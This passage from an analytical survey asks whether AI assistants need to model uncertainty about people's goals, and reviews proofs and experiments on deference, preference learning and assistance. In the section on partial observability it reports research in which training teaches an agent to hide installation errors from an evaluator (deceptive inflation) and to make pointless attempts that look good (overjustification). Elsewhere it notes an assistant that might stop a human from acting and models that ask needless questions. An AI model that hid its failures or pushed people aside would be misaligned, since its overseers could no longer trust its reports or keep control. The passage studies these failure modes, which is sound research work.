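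Once it has satisfied the higher priorities, Nayebi's assistant chooses the true message that it expects to produce the best task score, given how Alice is likely to respond. If it overvalues a hotel booking, it might mention the view and leave out the building site next door. Nayebi recognizes that a true message can omit something crucial, and relies on the low-impact utility to prevent the resulting harm. Whether it does depends on which other aims the designers include when they measure impact. An assistant that was unsure how much Alice minds noise would have its own reason to mention the building site, because it would then learn more from her answer about what the booking is worth to her.

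The guarantee of benefit becomes much weaker over many steps. Under Nayebi's definitions, his bound can guarantee a benefit only if the least the human can expect from a safe step is at least as large as the most she could get from any step. Almost no real task would meet that condition.

### Following instructions and seeking approval

Under Paul Christiano's definition, an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants, so its uncertainty about her goals concerns its knowledge rather than its alignment. An assistant that recognizes the limits of what it knows will usually serve her better, but by this definition it is no more aligned than one that doesn't.

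Christiano has also described an approval-directed agent, which takes the action it expects its overseer to rate most highly after thinking it over. If it expects her to disapprove of it resisting shutdown, it doesn't resist, even if it is sure of what she wants. It needs only a single estimate of the rating she would give each option. But its choices can be no better than her judgment, and she may approve of things that look good to her but aren't. Like Nayebi's assistant, it could be easy to correct and still fail to benefit her.

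The main objection to designs that rely on instructions is that instructions are ambiguous. If a man tells his assistant to cancel his Thursday meeting and he has two, the assistant is unsure what he wants and has to work out which one he means. On this view, replacing goals with instructions only moves the uncertainty from the goal to the meaning of the words. The objection has little force against an order to shut down, but much more against the broad principles that developers give language models. Benavoli and colleagues ask what it means to be helpful, harmless or honest in a specific context, and regard this as a problem for any ranking that places such principles near the top.

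The reply is that a system can deal with ambiguity without assigning probabilities to different meanings. In the diary example, it could follow a simple rule of asking whenever more than one entry fits the man's instruction. The rule would fail if the diary showed only one meeting and he was thinking of his dental appointment, but a system trained on many conversations might learn to ask in cases like that too. It would map instructions and circumstances to actions, including asking a question. Its training would not require it to list or weigh the possible meanings.

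A proponent of uncertainty may answer that a system which asks questions at the right moments must be weighing different meanings internally. It might be, but a rule can also produce good questions, so the questions alone don't show this. If representing uncertainty means giving weight to more than one account of what a person wants, someone has to look for those weights in the system. This counter-reply shows only that interpretation without probabilities is possible, and it leaves open how well such a system could perform.

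### Learning to respond without beliefs about preferences

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-authored, answers that question for a simple kind of assistance game. The game has many rounds, and the human's preference may change from one round to the next. In each round the human acts, the assistant responds, and both receive the reward.

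For instance, a woman who wants either tea or coffee might put out a cup or a mug each morning. The assistant then makes a drink and learns how much she liked it. It runs a separate learning routine for each action she might take. The routine for the mug learns from the rewards received on mornings when she put out a mug, and comes to favour the drinks that earned high rewards. The routines are standard and can adapt when the best response changes. According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the assistant needs to know only which actions it can take and what reward it received. It does not list her possible preferences or assign probabilities to them.

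They measure success by regret, the amount by which the pair's total reward falls short of a benchmark. The benchmark is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight. Over *T* rounds, regret grows no faster than about *T*^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

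A faster version reaches a rate of about √*T*, the best possible apart from logarithmic factors, but it requires the two players to agree on a code beforehand. When the human's strategy changes, she plays a sequence of actions from the code to alert the assistant, then tells it how to respond to her from then on, and it complies. This version of the assistant comes close to purely following instructions, and it has a better guarantee than the slower version.

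A table of responses could replace the assistant's beliefs in the original assistance game, but it would have to cover every possible history. The new algorithm learns a much smaller table, with one response for each human action. An assistant can therefore match the best guarantee available to efficient algorithms without representing uncertainty about what the human wants, even in the setting Russell uses to explain his principles.

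The assistant's routines try several responses and shift toward the better ones, but this isn't uncertainty about her preferences, because the routines track only which response scores best. If coffee scores badly after a mug, the routine doesn't distinguish between her disliking coffee and the assistant making it badly. An assistant with beliefs about her preferences could tell these apart, and could use the difference when she asked for something new.

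The result also depends on the assistant seeing the true reward after every round, which real assistants seldom do. The assistant learns partly by trying responses that may turn out badly, and because rewards stay between 0 and 1, a disaster counts for no more than one lost round. The model has no off switch, and the assistant cannot ask before acting. In the off-switch game, a robot must decide before anyone knows how its action will turn out, which is when doubt about a person's goals would be most useful.

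Learning could also be slow. If each side has ten actions, the slower bound gives no guarantee until the players have completed about a hundred million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Finally, the human does most of the planning. She uses a record of her past preferences to compute good strategies for both players, then plays her own part while the assistant adapts to it. She therefore has to know what she wants in every round, but a person who hasn't made up her mind doesn't know this.

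## Models of people who are unsure themselves

Most of the proofs and designs so far assume a person who knows what she wants, and often the relevant facts too. People seldom know this much when they choose. Suppose a woman values lunch from café A at 5 and lunch from café B at 8. She thinks there is an even chance that B is open, and going to a closed café is worth 0. Going to B is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 to her on average, so she goes to A.

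Her AI assistant knows that B is open and assumes that she knows it too, so it concludes that she prefers A. The next day she asks it to fetch lunch. B is open again, but the assistant goes to A, and she gets a lunch worth 5 instead of 8.

The assistant could still make this mistake even if it were uncertain about her goals. Suppose it starts with no idea which café she prefers and allows for her sometimes choosing badly, but doesn't account for her uncertainty about the facts. If she keeps avoiding B because she never knows whether it is open, each visit to A will make the assistant more confident that she prefers A.

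An assistant that knew she gave B an even chance of being open could conclude only that B is worth less than twice as much to her as A. She could still prefer either café, so modelling her doubt would prevent a false conclusion, but the assistant would need more evidence to learn which one she prefers. Her doubt also matters only if it changes her choice. If she had thought B more than 62.5% likely to be open, she would have gone there, and the assistant would have correctly concluded that she prefers B, even with a model that ignored her doubt.

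### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

A real assistant would not know her probability that B is open either. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers preferences, beliefs and weakness of will together from the route a simulated person takes through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. The program compares many possible people, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, which restaurants they think are open, how much they favour immediate rewards and how randomly they act. It assigns more probability to those who would be more likely to take the observed route.

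In one episode, someone takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. He may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, or he may have avoided the shorter route because it passes a doughnut shop and he expected to give in to temptation. The route is evidence that he likes noodles if the program models him as confident that the noodle shop was open, but otherwise it gives no information about whether he likes them.

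In another test, the simulated person chose the doughnut shop in two of three episodes. A program that allowed only for random errors would infer that he preferred doughnuts. The new program assigned a 59% probability that he preferred the vegetarian café, because his detour in the remaining episode looked like an attempt to avoid temptation.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with those of human subjects. They asked 71 people to explain a simulated person's route without telling them what he knew. The subjects and the program agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, and both rated false beliefs above temptation. In the test with three episodes, 54% of 50 subjects thought the simulated person preferred the vegetarian café. The paper gives a margin of error of seven percentage points, which includes an even split. If each subject answered once, the usual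 95% margin would be about fourteen points. Agreement with the subjects can't show that the program is right, because there was no real person whose preferences anyone could check. The results show that taking beliefs into account can change what a machine infers, but they don't show how much this would help anyone.

Doubt can even make a person's preferences easier to learn. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds that when a person makes yes-or-no decisions by weighing one kind of mistake against another, an observer can identify her preferences more easily if the decisions are more uncertain. The café example suggests why. If the woman always knew whether B was open, her choices would reveal that she preferred it but not by how much. Suppose instead that the chance of B being open varied from day to day, and that the assistant knew what chance she gave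 it. The assistant would see her switch to B when the chance passed 62.5%, and could infer that A was worth 62.5% as much to her as B. An assistant that ignored her doubts would mistake her switches between cafés for changes of mind.

### People who are still learning what they like

The woman might know that B is open but never have eaten there, so her doubt is about her own tastes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone in this position. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among options whose average rewards are unknown at first. In each round of the assistive version, the human asks for an option, and the robot gives her either that option or another. The robot sees what she asks for but not the reward she experiences.

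If a person already knows what she likes and asks for her favourite more often than anything else, the robot can supply whatever she has requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected loss then stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are. The same strategy can fail when she is still learning what she likes. She might try A, like it well enough and keep asking for it. The robot would then keep supplying A, and neither would find out that she would have liked B more. Chan and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind the average loss per round never shrinks to zero.

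They also simulated games of 50 rounds with four options, each of which paid 1 or 0 with its own unknown probability. Each simulated human used one of five learning strategies, and the researchers trained one robot to help with each strategy. They also tested a robot trained to help someone who knew her favourite from the start and only occasionally chose at random. The table shows how much each robot changed the total reward compared with no help.

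| How the simulated person chooses | Robot trained for this person | Robot trained for someone who knows her favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the option with the best record so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option that paid, and otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Takes each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could turn out to be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
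| Explores in a nearly optimal way | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot that assumed the person already knew her favourite did worse than giving no help in four of the five cases. The last row is negative even for the robot with the right model, because that person needed no help and the robot's training was imperfect.

The opposite mistake, treating someone who knew her favourite as a learner, was usually less harmful. A person who knew her favourite gained 1.46 from the robot trained for her. She also gained between 0.24 and 1.28 from four of the five robots trained for learners, but lost 3.09 with the fifth. A robot trained for the wrong kind of learner can also do harm. The person in the second row lost 2.21 with the robot trained for the person in the last row, which was worse than her result with the robot trained for someone who knew her favourite.

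The person who gained most from the robot's help learns poorly on her own. She repeats an option if it gave a reward and switches if it didn't, so she never settles on the best one. But each request shows whether the previous option gave a reward, so the robot can do the learning for her. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot's performance is limited by how much the person's requests reveal about which option is best.

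These results support paying attention to the person's own uncertainty, but they don't show that the robot has to represent it. The robots were neural networks that chose an option based on the person's requests and the robot's own past choices. A network may have come to track what the person had learned, but the researchers didn't build in a component for this. They also prove that a simple rule works in the long run for anyone who asks most often for the option with the best record so far. The robot supplies the option the person has requested most often, but makes them try each of the others on a fixed schedule that becomes sparser over time. The designers need to know that people may explore too little, but a robot that follows the schedule needs no probabilities about what this person is unsure of.

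The simulated people had fixed tastes that experience would reveal. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple strategies in place of real human behaviour. A robot with the wrong model of learning can do harm, so the size of any benefit to real people is unknown.

### Judging work that one can't fully see

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training favours outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the evaluators saw everything that matters and made only random errors of a standard kind, a learner with enough comparisons could work out how much better they think one outcome is than another, and so which behaviour is best.

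In practice, evaluators often see only part of what a system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, whose authors include Russell and Dragan, analyse an evaluator who forms beliefs about the rest and compares outputs in the light of them. Standard training then favours whatever looks best to her. The paper defines two ways in which this goes wrong, both relative to the behaviour that really is best:

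- In *deceptive inflation*, the system makes her overestimate its work by more, and so looks better to her.
- In *overjustification*, the system makes her underestimate its work by less, but does worse work as a result.

Suppose an AI agent has to install a program, and the evaluator sees only a log. A successful installation is worth 6 to her. A failure with an error message is worth −5, and a failure with the message hidden is worth −6, because it is harder to fix. Not trying is worth 0. The log is blank both when the agent doesn't try and when it fails and hides the error.

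| What the agent does | Real value, case 1 | Value as she sees it, case 1 | Real value, case 2 | Value as she sees it, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try, and show any error | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| Try, and hide any error | 0 | 1.5 | −4.8 | −4.26 |
| Don't try | 0 | −3 | 0 | −5.4 |

In case 1, installation works half the time, and she thinks a blank log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt. Training teaches the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. In case 2, installation works only 10% of the time, and she is 90% sure that a blank log means a hidden failure. The agent should not try, but not trying would look very bad to her, so it learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, which is overjustification. The table's numbers are new, but they lead to the same choices as the paper's simulations.

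Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever standard training and the person's real values favour entirely different behaviour, as long as the same events always produce the same observations.

They then tried giving the learner the evaluator's exact beliefs about each log. In four simulated settings, standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for her beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting was not enough to determine what she valued.

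The remaining failure was in case 1. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors, so her feedback reveals only the average value of these two kinds of success. A learner could therefore fit all of her feedback and still conclude that she especially likes successes in which the agent would have hidden an error. So even an exact model of a person's doubts is not always enough to learn what she values. They prove that when the feedback does contain enough information, a small error in the model of her beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

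No one could write down the probability that a person gives to every possible sequence of events, and people don't think that way. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe a person's beliefs in terms of the features she cares about. They recall an early experiment with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators who watched it on video sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong movement. A learner with an accurate model of their beliefs could have attributed their approval to grasping.

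Suppose a woman rates a cleaning robot's work from photographs. She sees a clean floor, assumes that the vase outside the frame is intact, and gives a rating of 10. She gives a 7 to another photograph, which shows a dirty floor and an intact vase. Given what she believed each time, the learner can infer that an intact vase is worth 7 and a clean floor 3. A clean floor with a broken vase is therefore worth only 3, although she would rate a photograph of it 10 if the vase was out of sight. If every photograph had made her believe that the floor was clean and the vase intact, the learner could not have separated the two values.

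Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The learner can recover her values if every set of features that might really occur can be built by combining her beliefs about the things she rated. But the learner must already know which features she cares about and what she believes on seeing each photograph. They point out that one can always describe her as caring about a single feature called "goodness", but the learner could use that description only if it already knew her values. Modelling her beliefs is therefore useful only if they are easier to find out than her values.

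They also show that a broader model can replace the exact one under certain conditions. They suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of large AI models, but the paper is theoretical and does not test this.

### Choices between options a person can't rank

All of these methods assume that the person has a definite preference, even if she lacks facts or experience. Preference data often builds in this assumption, because annotators have to pick one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will appear boundedly rational to the learner. She may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, and the learner will treat the reversal as an error.

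This can affect even decisions she has no doubts about. Rob, the assistant in the original hotel example, stops asking Alice if it estimates that she is wrong more than about 31% of the time. If it based that estimate on choices she was torn over and made each way about half the time, it would stop asking her even about hotels on which she had a clear opinion.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore drop the assumption that the person can rank every pair of options. In their model, she may have more than one utility function, and the robot must learn them all. For example, a patient comparing three answers to a question about her illness might care about both accuracy and kindness but have no fixed way to trade one against the other.

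| Answer | Accuracy | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 3 |
| Second | 5 | 6 |
| Third | 5 | 7 |

She always picks the third answer over the second because it is equally accurate and kinder. When the first answer is paired with either of the others, she picks the first about half the time. A learner with a single utility function would conclude that the first answer is about as good as each of the others, so the second and third should be about equally good. But she never picks the second over the third. Two utility functions explain all her choices. The third answer is at least as good as the second on both functions and better on one, while the first is better than the other two answers on one function and worse on the other.

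A system needs data in which people can decline to choose if it is to learn two functions. Benavoli and colleagues describe a person by the options she would keep from any given set, and she can keep more than one. A learner can then look for two functions such that she rejects an option only when another scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one.

Such a robot treats both functions as hers, though it may still be unsure about the details of each. If it knows both functions and they rank her options differently, it can recognize that she is torn and leave the decision to her, instead of averaging the two as if they were guesses at a single function. But the robot may not be able to tell from a few choices whether she was torn, indifferent or not paying attention. If it assumed she was torn whenever she hesitated, it would leave her with decisions it could easily have made.

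### What the person believes about the AI

A person can also be wrong about the AI. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, argue that what people ask for depends on what they expect the AI to do. They call a stated goal misaligned if the AI could achieve it with a plan that didn't achieve everything the person really wanted.

In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves are of poor quality, and she forgot to say she wanted good ones. She also gives the robot a plan: fetch the ladder, climb up to the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, but the plan is still useful. If the robot knows what she believes about it, it can work out how she expected the kitchen to end up. There would be a cup of tea made with good leaves, and the ladder would be by the cupboard. Her real goal must be among these facts, so the robot can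 ask which ones matter and then find its own way to achieve them.

Mechergui and Sreedharan say that just asking her whether she wanted anything else might not work, because people leave out things they can't imagine going wrong. For example, nobody would think to specify that tea should contain water. If the robot only told her that it couldn't climb, it would correct her belief but might not discover that she wanted better leaves. She is mistaken about the robot, not unsure, so the example supports perspective-taking but doesn't show that the robot must represent any doubt of hers. The formal account also assumes that actions have predictable results and that the person and the robot describe the world with the same set of facts. The paper evaluates how much computation its method takes, not whether the method would help people.

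In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot each also consider how the other will interpret their actions. They are building a shape from blocks, and only the person knows which shape she wants. They have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. A squat shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

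Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability that she wants the squat shape, and assumes that she acts as she would if she were working alone. She would then always put her block at the side for the squat shape, and would do so half the time for the tall one. If she puts it at the side, the probability of the squat shape rises from *b* to 2*b* / (1 + *b*), or from 20% to 33%. That is still less than half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also makes the tall shape. When *b* is below a third, she can't get the squat shape whatever she does, even if she never makes a mistake.

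The proposed robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put her block on top to leave no doubt. So it takes a block at the side to mean the squat shape, whatever probability it started with. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to find the best joint strategy if each goal has actions that signal only that goal and signalling never makes the result worse.

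The person must also choose her actions to signal which shape she wants. Suppose the 20% is accurate and she acts as if she were alone. The simpler robot builds the wrong shape whenever she wants the squat one, which is 20% of the time. The robot that looks for signals builds the wrong shape whenever she wants the tall one but starts at the side, which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to what people do, which gives them more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. That is true for someone who learns the signals. But she knows from the start which shape she wants, and the robot's uncertainty is gone after one move. The result therefore shows the value of mutual understanding, but not of modelling a person's doubts about her own goals.

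### When it is enough to inform the person

A rule of always reporting opening hours would solve the café problem more simply than a model of the woman's doubts. The assistant would tell her that B is open, and she would then choose B, gain 3 and show which café she prefers. The assistant wouldn't need to know what probability she had given to B being open, or how much she liked either café.

Several of the formal results support this. Human feedback works well in theory when the evaluator sees everything, and a robot can easily help someone who already knows what she likes. Garber and colleagues found that an AI able to report everything it has observed can always defer without loss. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing cheap evaluations with expensive ones in which the evaluator sees everything, or letting her question the system about what it did. Both proposals could reduce the need to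 model her beliefs, though questioning the system helps only if she can learn what it knows in terms she understands.

Informing people also takes up their time. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent writes long logs that the evaluator doesn't want, because without them she would doubt that the installation had worked. An assistant that reported every fact about every café would be just as tiresome. A model of what its user already knows would help it choose what to report, but a simpler rule might be good enough. It could report only facts that would change the best choice for someone with ordinary tastes, and let the user ask for the rest.

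The assistant can't inform people who have already chosen. If it learns from a record of where they ate last year, it has to allow for what they knew at the time or risk repeating the café mistake. It can tell her that B is open, but it doesn't know whether she will like the food, so the most it can do is suggest that she try it. If she knows both cafés well and still can't decide between them, she isn't missing any fact that the assistant could supply.

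## Experiments comparing assistants with and without a model of human goals

Most of the evidence so far comes from proofs and simulated people, but researchers have also built assistants and tested them with real users. None of the following studies compares two assistants that differ only in whether they represent uncertainty about the person's goals, so other differences between the assistants may have affected the results.

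### Robots that learn from a push

In Dragan's two videos of a robot carrying a mug, only one robot stays low after a push. The videos resemble a comparison between robots with and without a model of human goals. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) draws the same contrast in general terms. Under shared control, a person can push a robot off its path for a moment, but the robot's long-term behaviour doesn't change. Other robots treat the push as intentional, compare it with what they were doing, and infer what the person wants.

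But the two robots differ in more than uncertainty, because only the second one learns. Suppose a third robot had a single best guess about the right height and lowered it by a fixed amount after each push. It would also keep the mug low, without assigning probabilities to anything. If someone bumped the arm by accident, a robot that used probabilities and was already fairly sure of the right height could discount the bump, but the third robot would change its guess by the same amount as before. A fair test of uncertainty would have to include a robot like the third.

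Maggie Jackson's article in Skeptic quotes a participant in an early study of uncertain robots, who said the robot "seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about". A robot that made a single good guess about the participant's goals might have earned the same praise. Jackson also describes an experiment in which people saw a robot as more intelligent when it voiced uncertainty about a moral dilemma than when it claimed to be sure. This shows how people judge robots, which may have little to do with how well the robots serve them.

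### Building a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier ones had fewer than 20. The game is set in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. A human player has to build a particular house from a plan that the assistant, working in the same space, can't see. Both players earn a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both can lose one for a mistake.

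The assistant is a neural network that takes in what both players have done so far. For every location, it estimates the probability that the plan has each type of block there, including air. It also predicts the human's next move, proposes its own moves and estimates how many points are still to come. During training, a search procedure adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero uses these outputs to test sequences of moves. The search draws the human's responses from the network's predictions and scores each move by averaging over the plans to which the network assigns some probability.

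Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that a spot should hold a stone block and a 40% chance that it should stay empty. Placing the block is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so it is better than doing nothing. An assistant that acted only on its best guess would place the block too. Probabilities can still help the assistant decide the order of its work, since it can start with the blocks it is surest of and leave the doubtful ones until the human has built more.

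Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with several others, using two simulated humans. The second was a better imitation of real players.

| Simulated human | Assistant | Share of house finished | Human's building moves | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| First | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| First | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
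| Second | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Second | Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Second | Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Second | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

PPO is a standard method of learning by trial and error. The first version here lost points on most of its attempts early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best PPO version in the table needed extra rewards and did not predict the plan separately.

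Predicting the plan didn't help by itself. When Laidlaw and colleagues added plan prediction to the best version of PPO, the share the assistant built fell from 7.2% to 2.8%, so AssistanceZero's advantage probably came from combining the predictions with search. AssistanceZero also did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training. It then chose moves directly from the history of play, without using the probabilities it had assigned to different plans. (It may still encode guesses about the plan internally, since all its outputs come from the same layers.) Explicit probabilities therefore seem to have been useful for training the assistant but unnecessary afterward.

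The other two assistants are harder to compare with AssistanceZero because they had much less practice at assisting than its total of about eight million moves. The autocomplete assistant learned to predict what a human builder would do next and acted only when it was confident. The imitation assistant started from the autocomplete model and then learned from nine recorded games in which an expert helped someone build.

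Sixteen people then each built one house five times, first for practice and after that in four conditions in random order. They rated helpfulness out of 5, giving the imitation assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human, who couldn't see the plan either, 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building moves with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed that it broke other wrong blocks itself after they had broken one or two.

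These results show that assistance games can produce a useful assistant in a fairly complex task. To measure how much the uncertainty contributed, the researchers would have to replace the probabilities with the single most likely plan while keeping the search and training the same. They didn't report this comparison.

### Asking before answering

The people whose feedback trains language models usually judge single replies. A clarifying question doesn't answer the user's request, so a judge may prefer a reply that guesses what the user meant. In two studies, the reward for a question instead depends on what happens after the user responds.

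*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) trains a model to choose between asking for clarification and answering directly when users ask short factual questions. For example, someone who asks which country has won the most football championships might mean soccer or American football. The model proposes several clarifying questions, and simulated users with different meanings in mind respond to each. Training then favours the question that lets the model give the most users the answer they wanted. If answering directly would satisfy as many users, training favours the direct answer.

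The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The score, out of 100, combines the share of expected answers the model gave with the share of its answers that were right.

| What the model does | Replies per request | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, trained on judgments of single replies | 2 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, trained on what happens next | 2 | 36.5 |
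| Chooses whether to ask | 1.57 | 29.1 |

The two models that always ask learned from the same candidate questions and differed only in how the researchers ranked those questions. The 5.6-point gap between the models therefore shows the value of looking ahead rather than of representing uncertainty, since neither model had a separate component for that.

Asking also raised the score on questions with only one accepted answer, from 31.2 to 42.9, so some of the gain doesn't come from learning what the user means. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help models find correct answers in general. But their simulated users knew the answers. The researchers discarded responses that contained the answer, though the rest could still have included hints. A real person who asks a factual question usually can't give such hints, because she doesn't know the answer.

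The models were much worse at deciding when to ask. With Llama 2, the selective model scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random. Its choices matched people's judgments of whether a question was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was somewhat better at recognizing when its direct answer would be correct.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the same idea to longer conversations. Their method simulates several more turns after each possible reply, with another language model playing the user. It rewards the reply if the task succeeds, the text isn't too long, and a language model judges the conversation engaging. They compared the trained model with the original and with a version prompted to ask questions. The trained model solved 13% of coding tasks, against 11% for the prompted version, and 16.5% of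 mathematics problems, against 12.5%. It also scored much higher for interactivity, but the training had directly rewarded something similar.

In a study of 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. So extra questions can save time overall, but people took longer with the prompted version, which often asked unnecessary questions, than with the original.

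The trained model also asked unnecessary questions. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. If ten of every hundred requests were ambiguous, it would ask for clarification on about five of those ten and about 25 of the 90 clear ones.

Neither study gives a model explicit probabilities over what the user might want. The models are trained to ask a question in some cases and answer in others. The uncertainty is mostly in the training, which uses simulated users who want different things. Zhang and colleagues also sampled a model's answers repeatedly to find questions it might interpret in several ways. The trained models may have learned to represent competing interpretations internally, but neither study tests this. Both used models with seven or eight billion parameters, which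 were small even then, so the figures may not carry over to current assistants.

### Helping without inferring goals

Other assistants don't try to work out what the person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed that an assistant should instead increase a person's ability to affect her surroundings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to more complex tasks. Dragan, who called uncertainty the key foundation for alignment, co-wrote both papers.

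These assistants try to increase a quantity called empowerment, which Myers and colleagues measure by how much information a person's present action provides about what will happen later. Suppose a woman is in a room with four jammed doors. She will still be in the room whichever door she tries, so her empowerment is zero. An assistant can help her without knowing where she wants to go by clearing all four doors. If she is then equally likely to use any of them, her choice provides two bits of information about where she will end up.

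This measure depends on what she does as well as what she could do. If she always goes to the same door, her choice provides no information, so clearing that door adds nothing to her measured empowerment. An assistant that uses this measure can therefore have little reason to help people with fixed habits. Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, more empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for people's average reward. But the proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything they could want. The designers have therefore allowed for uncertainty about goals, but the assistant never tries to reduce it.

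They tested their assistant with simulated cooks in Overcooked, a cooking game. In three kitchens, the cook and the assistant together scored 72, 8.4 and 91. With an assistant that inferred the cook's reward, the scores were 60, 6.0 and 39, and with one that moved at random, they were 59, 6.0 and 69. The assistant that inferred the reward was a weak competitor, since it did worse than random movement in the last kitchen. It also appears to have used a single estimate of the reward, so these results don't show that their assistant would beat one that represents uncertainty about the reward.

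Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, built a coding assistant on the same principle. They used a language model to measure how predictable each stretch of a program was, then trained the assistant to write only the predictable part and stop where the programmer would have a real choice to make. In tests with a simulated programmer, a Llama model trained this way had more than twice the success rate of the best alternative.

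Eighteen people also tried the assistant on short programming problems and compared it with the same Llama model without this training, limited to about 20 word fragments per suggestion. Fourteen said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other model, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance.

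The study shows that stopping at the right moment can be better than stopping at a fixed length. Neither assistant had a model of the programmer's goals, so the study doesn't show that inferring them is unnecessary. The method also still involves uncertainty, but about what the programmer will write next rather than what she wants.

The autocomplete assistant in Minecraft also relied on predicting the person's next action, but it built only about 2% of the house. Such predictions may be enough in a code editor, where the assistant continues from where the programmer stopped. A building partner is more useful if it works on a different part of the house, which requires some idea of the plan.

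People also don't always need more options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to stop them having children for that reason. Myers and colleagues also point out that designers have to decide whose options the assistant should increase.

The coding assistant could fail in more ordinary ways. A beginner may know what her program should do but not how to write the difficult part. That part is hard to predict, so the assistant stops where she needs help. An experienced programmer may want something unusual, such as an email to every customer except those who have opted out. The predictable code would email everyone, and if she doesn't notice, her program will do what the assistant predicted instead of what she wanted.

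### Short tasks with fixed goals

In nearly all these experiments, the goal is fixed before the task begins. The researchers have a plan of the house, a set of tests for the code or a list of correct answers, so they can score the result. As a result, the experiments mainly test the AI's uncertainty about goals and provide little evidence about how it should treat people who are unsure of their own goals.

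The people who wrote documents in Wu and colleagues' study are a partial exception, because they started with only a rough idea of what they wanted to write. One praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of", which helps someone who hasn't made up her mind. But an assistant could also lead her toward ideas she would later reject, and ratings she gives at the end of the conversation can't measure this.

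Mistakes in these tasks also do little harm and are easy to undo. The proofs about deference concern a machine that might do serious harm and might have a reason to resist correction, but in Minecraft a player can break a misplaced block. A good score doesn't show that an assistant would accept being switched off. In one experiment with PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own moves. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might prevent the human from acting so that it could act instead. The change still raised the share of the house that the pair finished from 72.4% to 74.0%.

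The assistants that widen people's options can help someone toward a goal without being told it or inferring it, so useful help does not always require a model of the person's goals. They are much weaker counterexamples to the claim about alignment, which concerns open-ended work in which nobody can specify the whole goal or check everything the system does.

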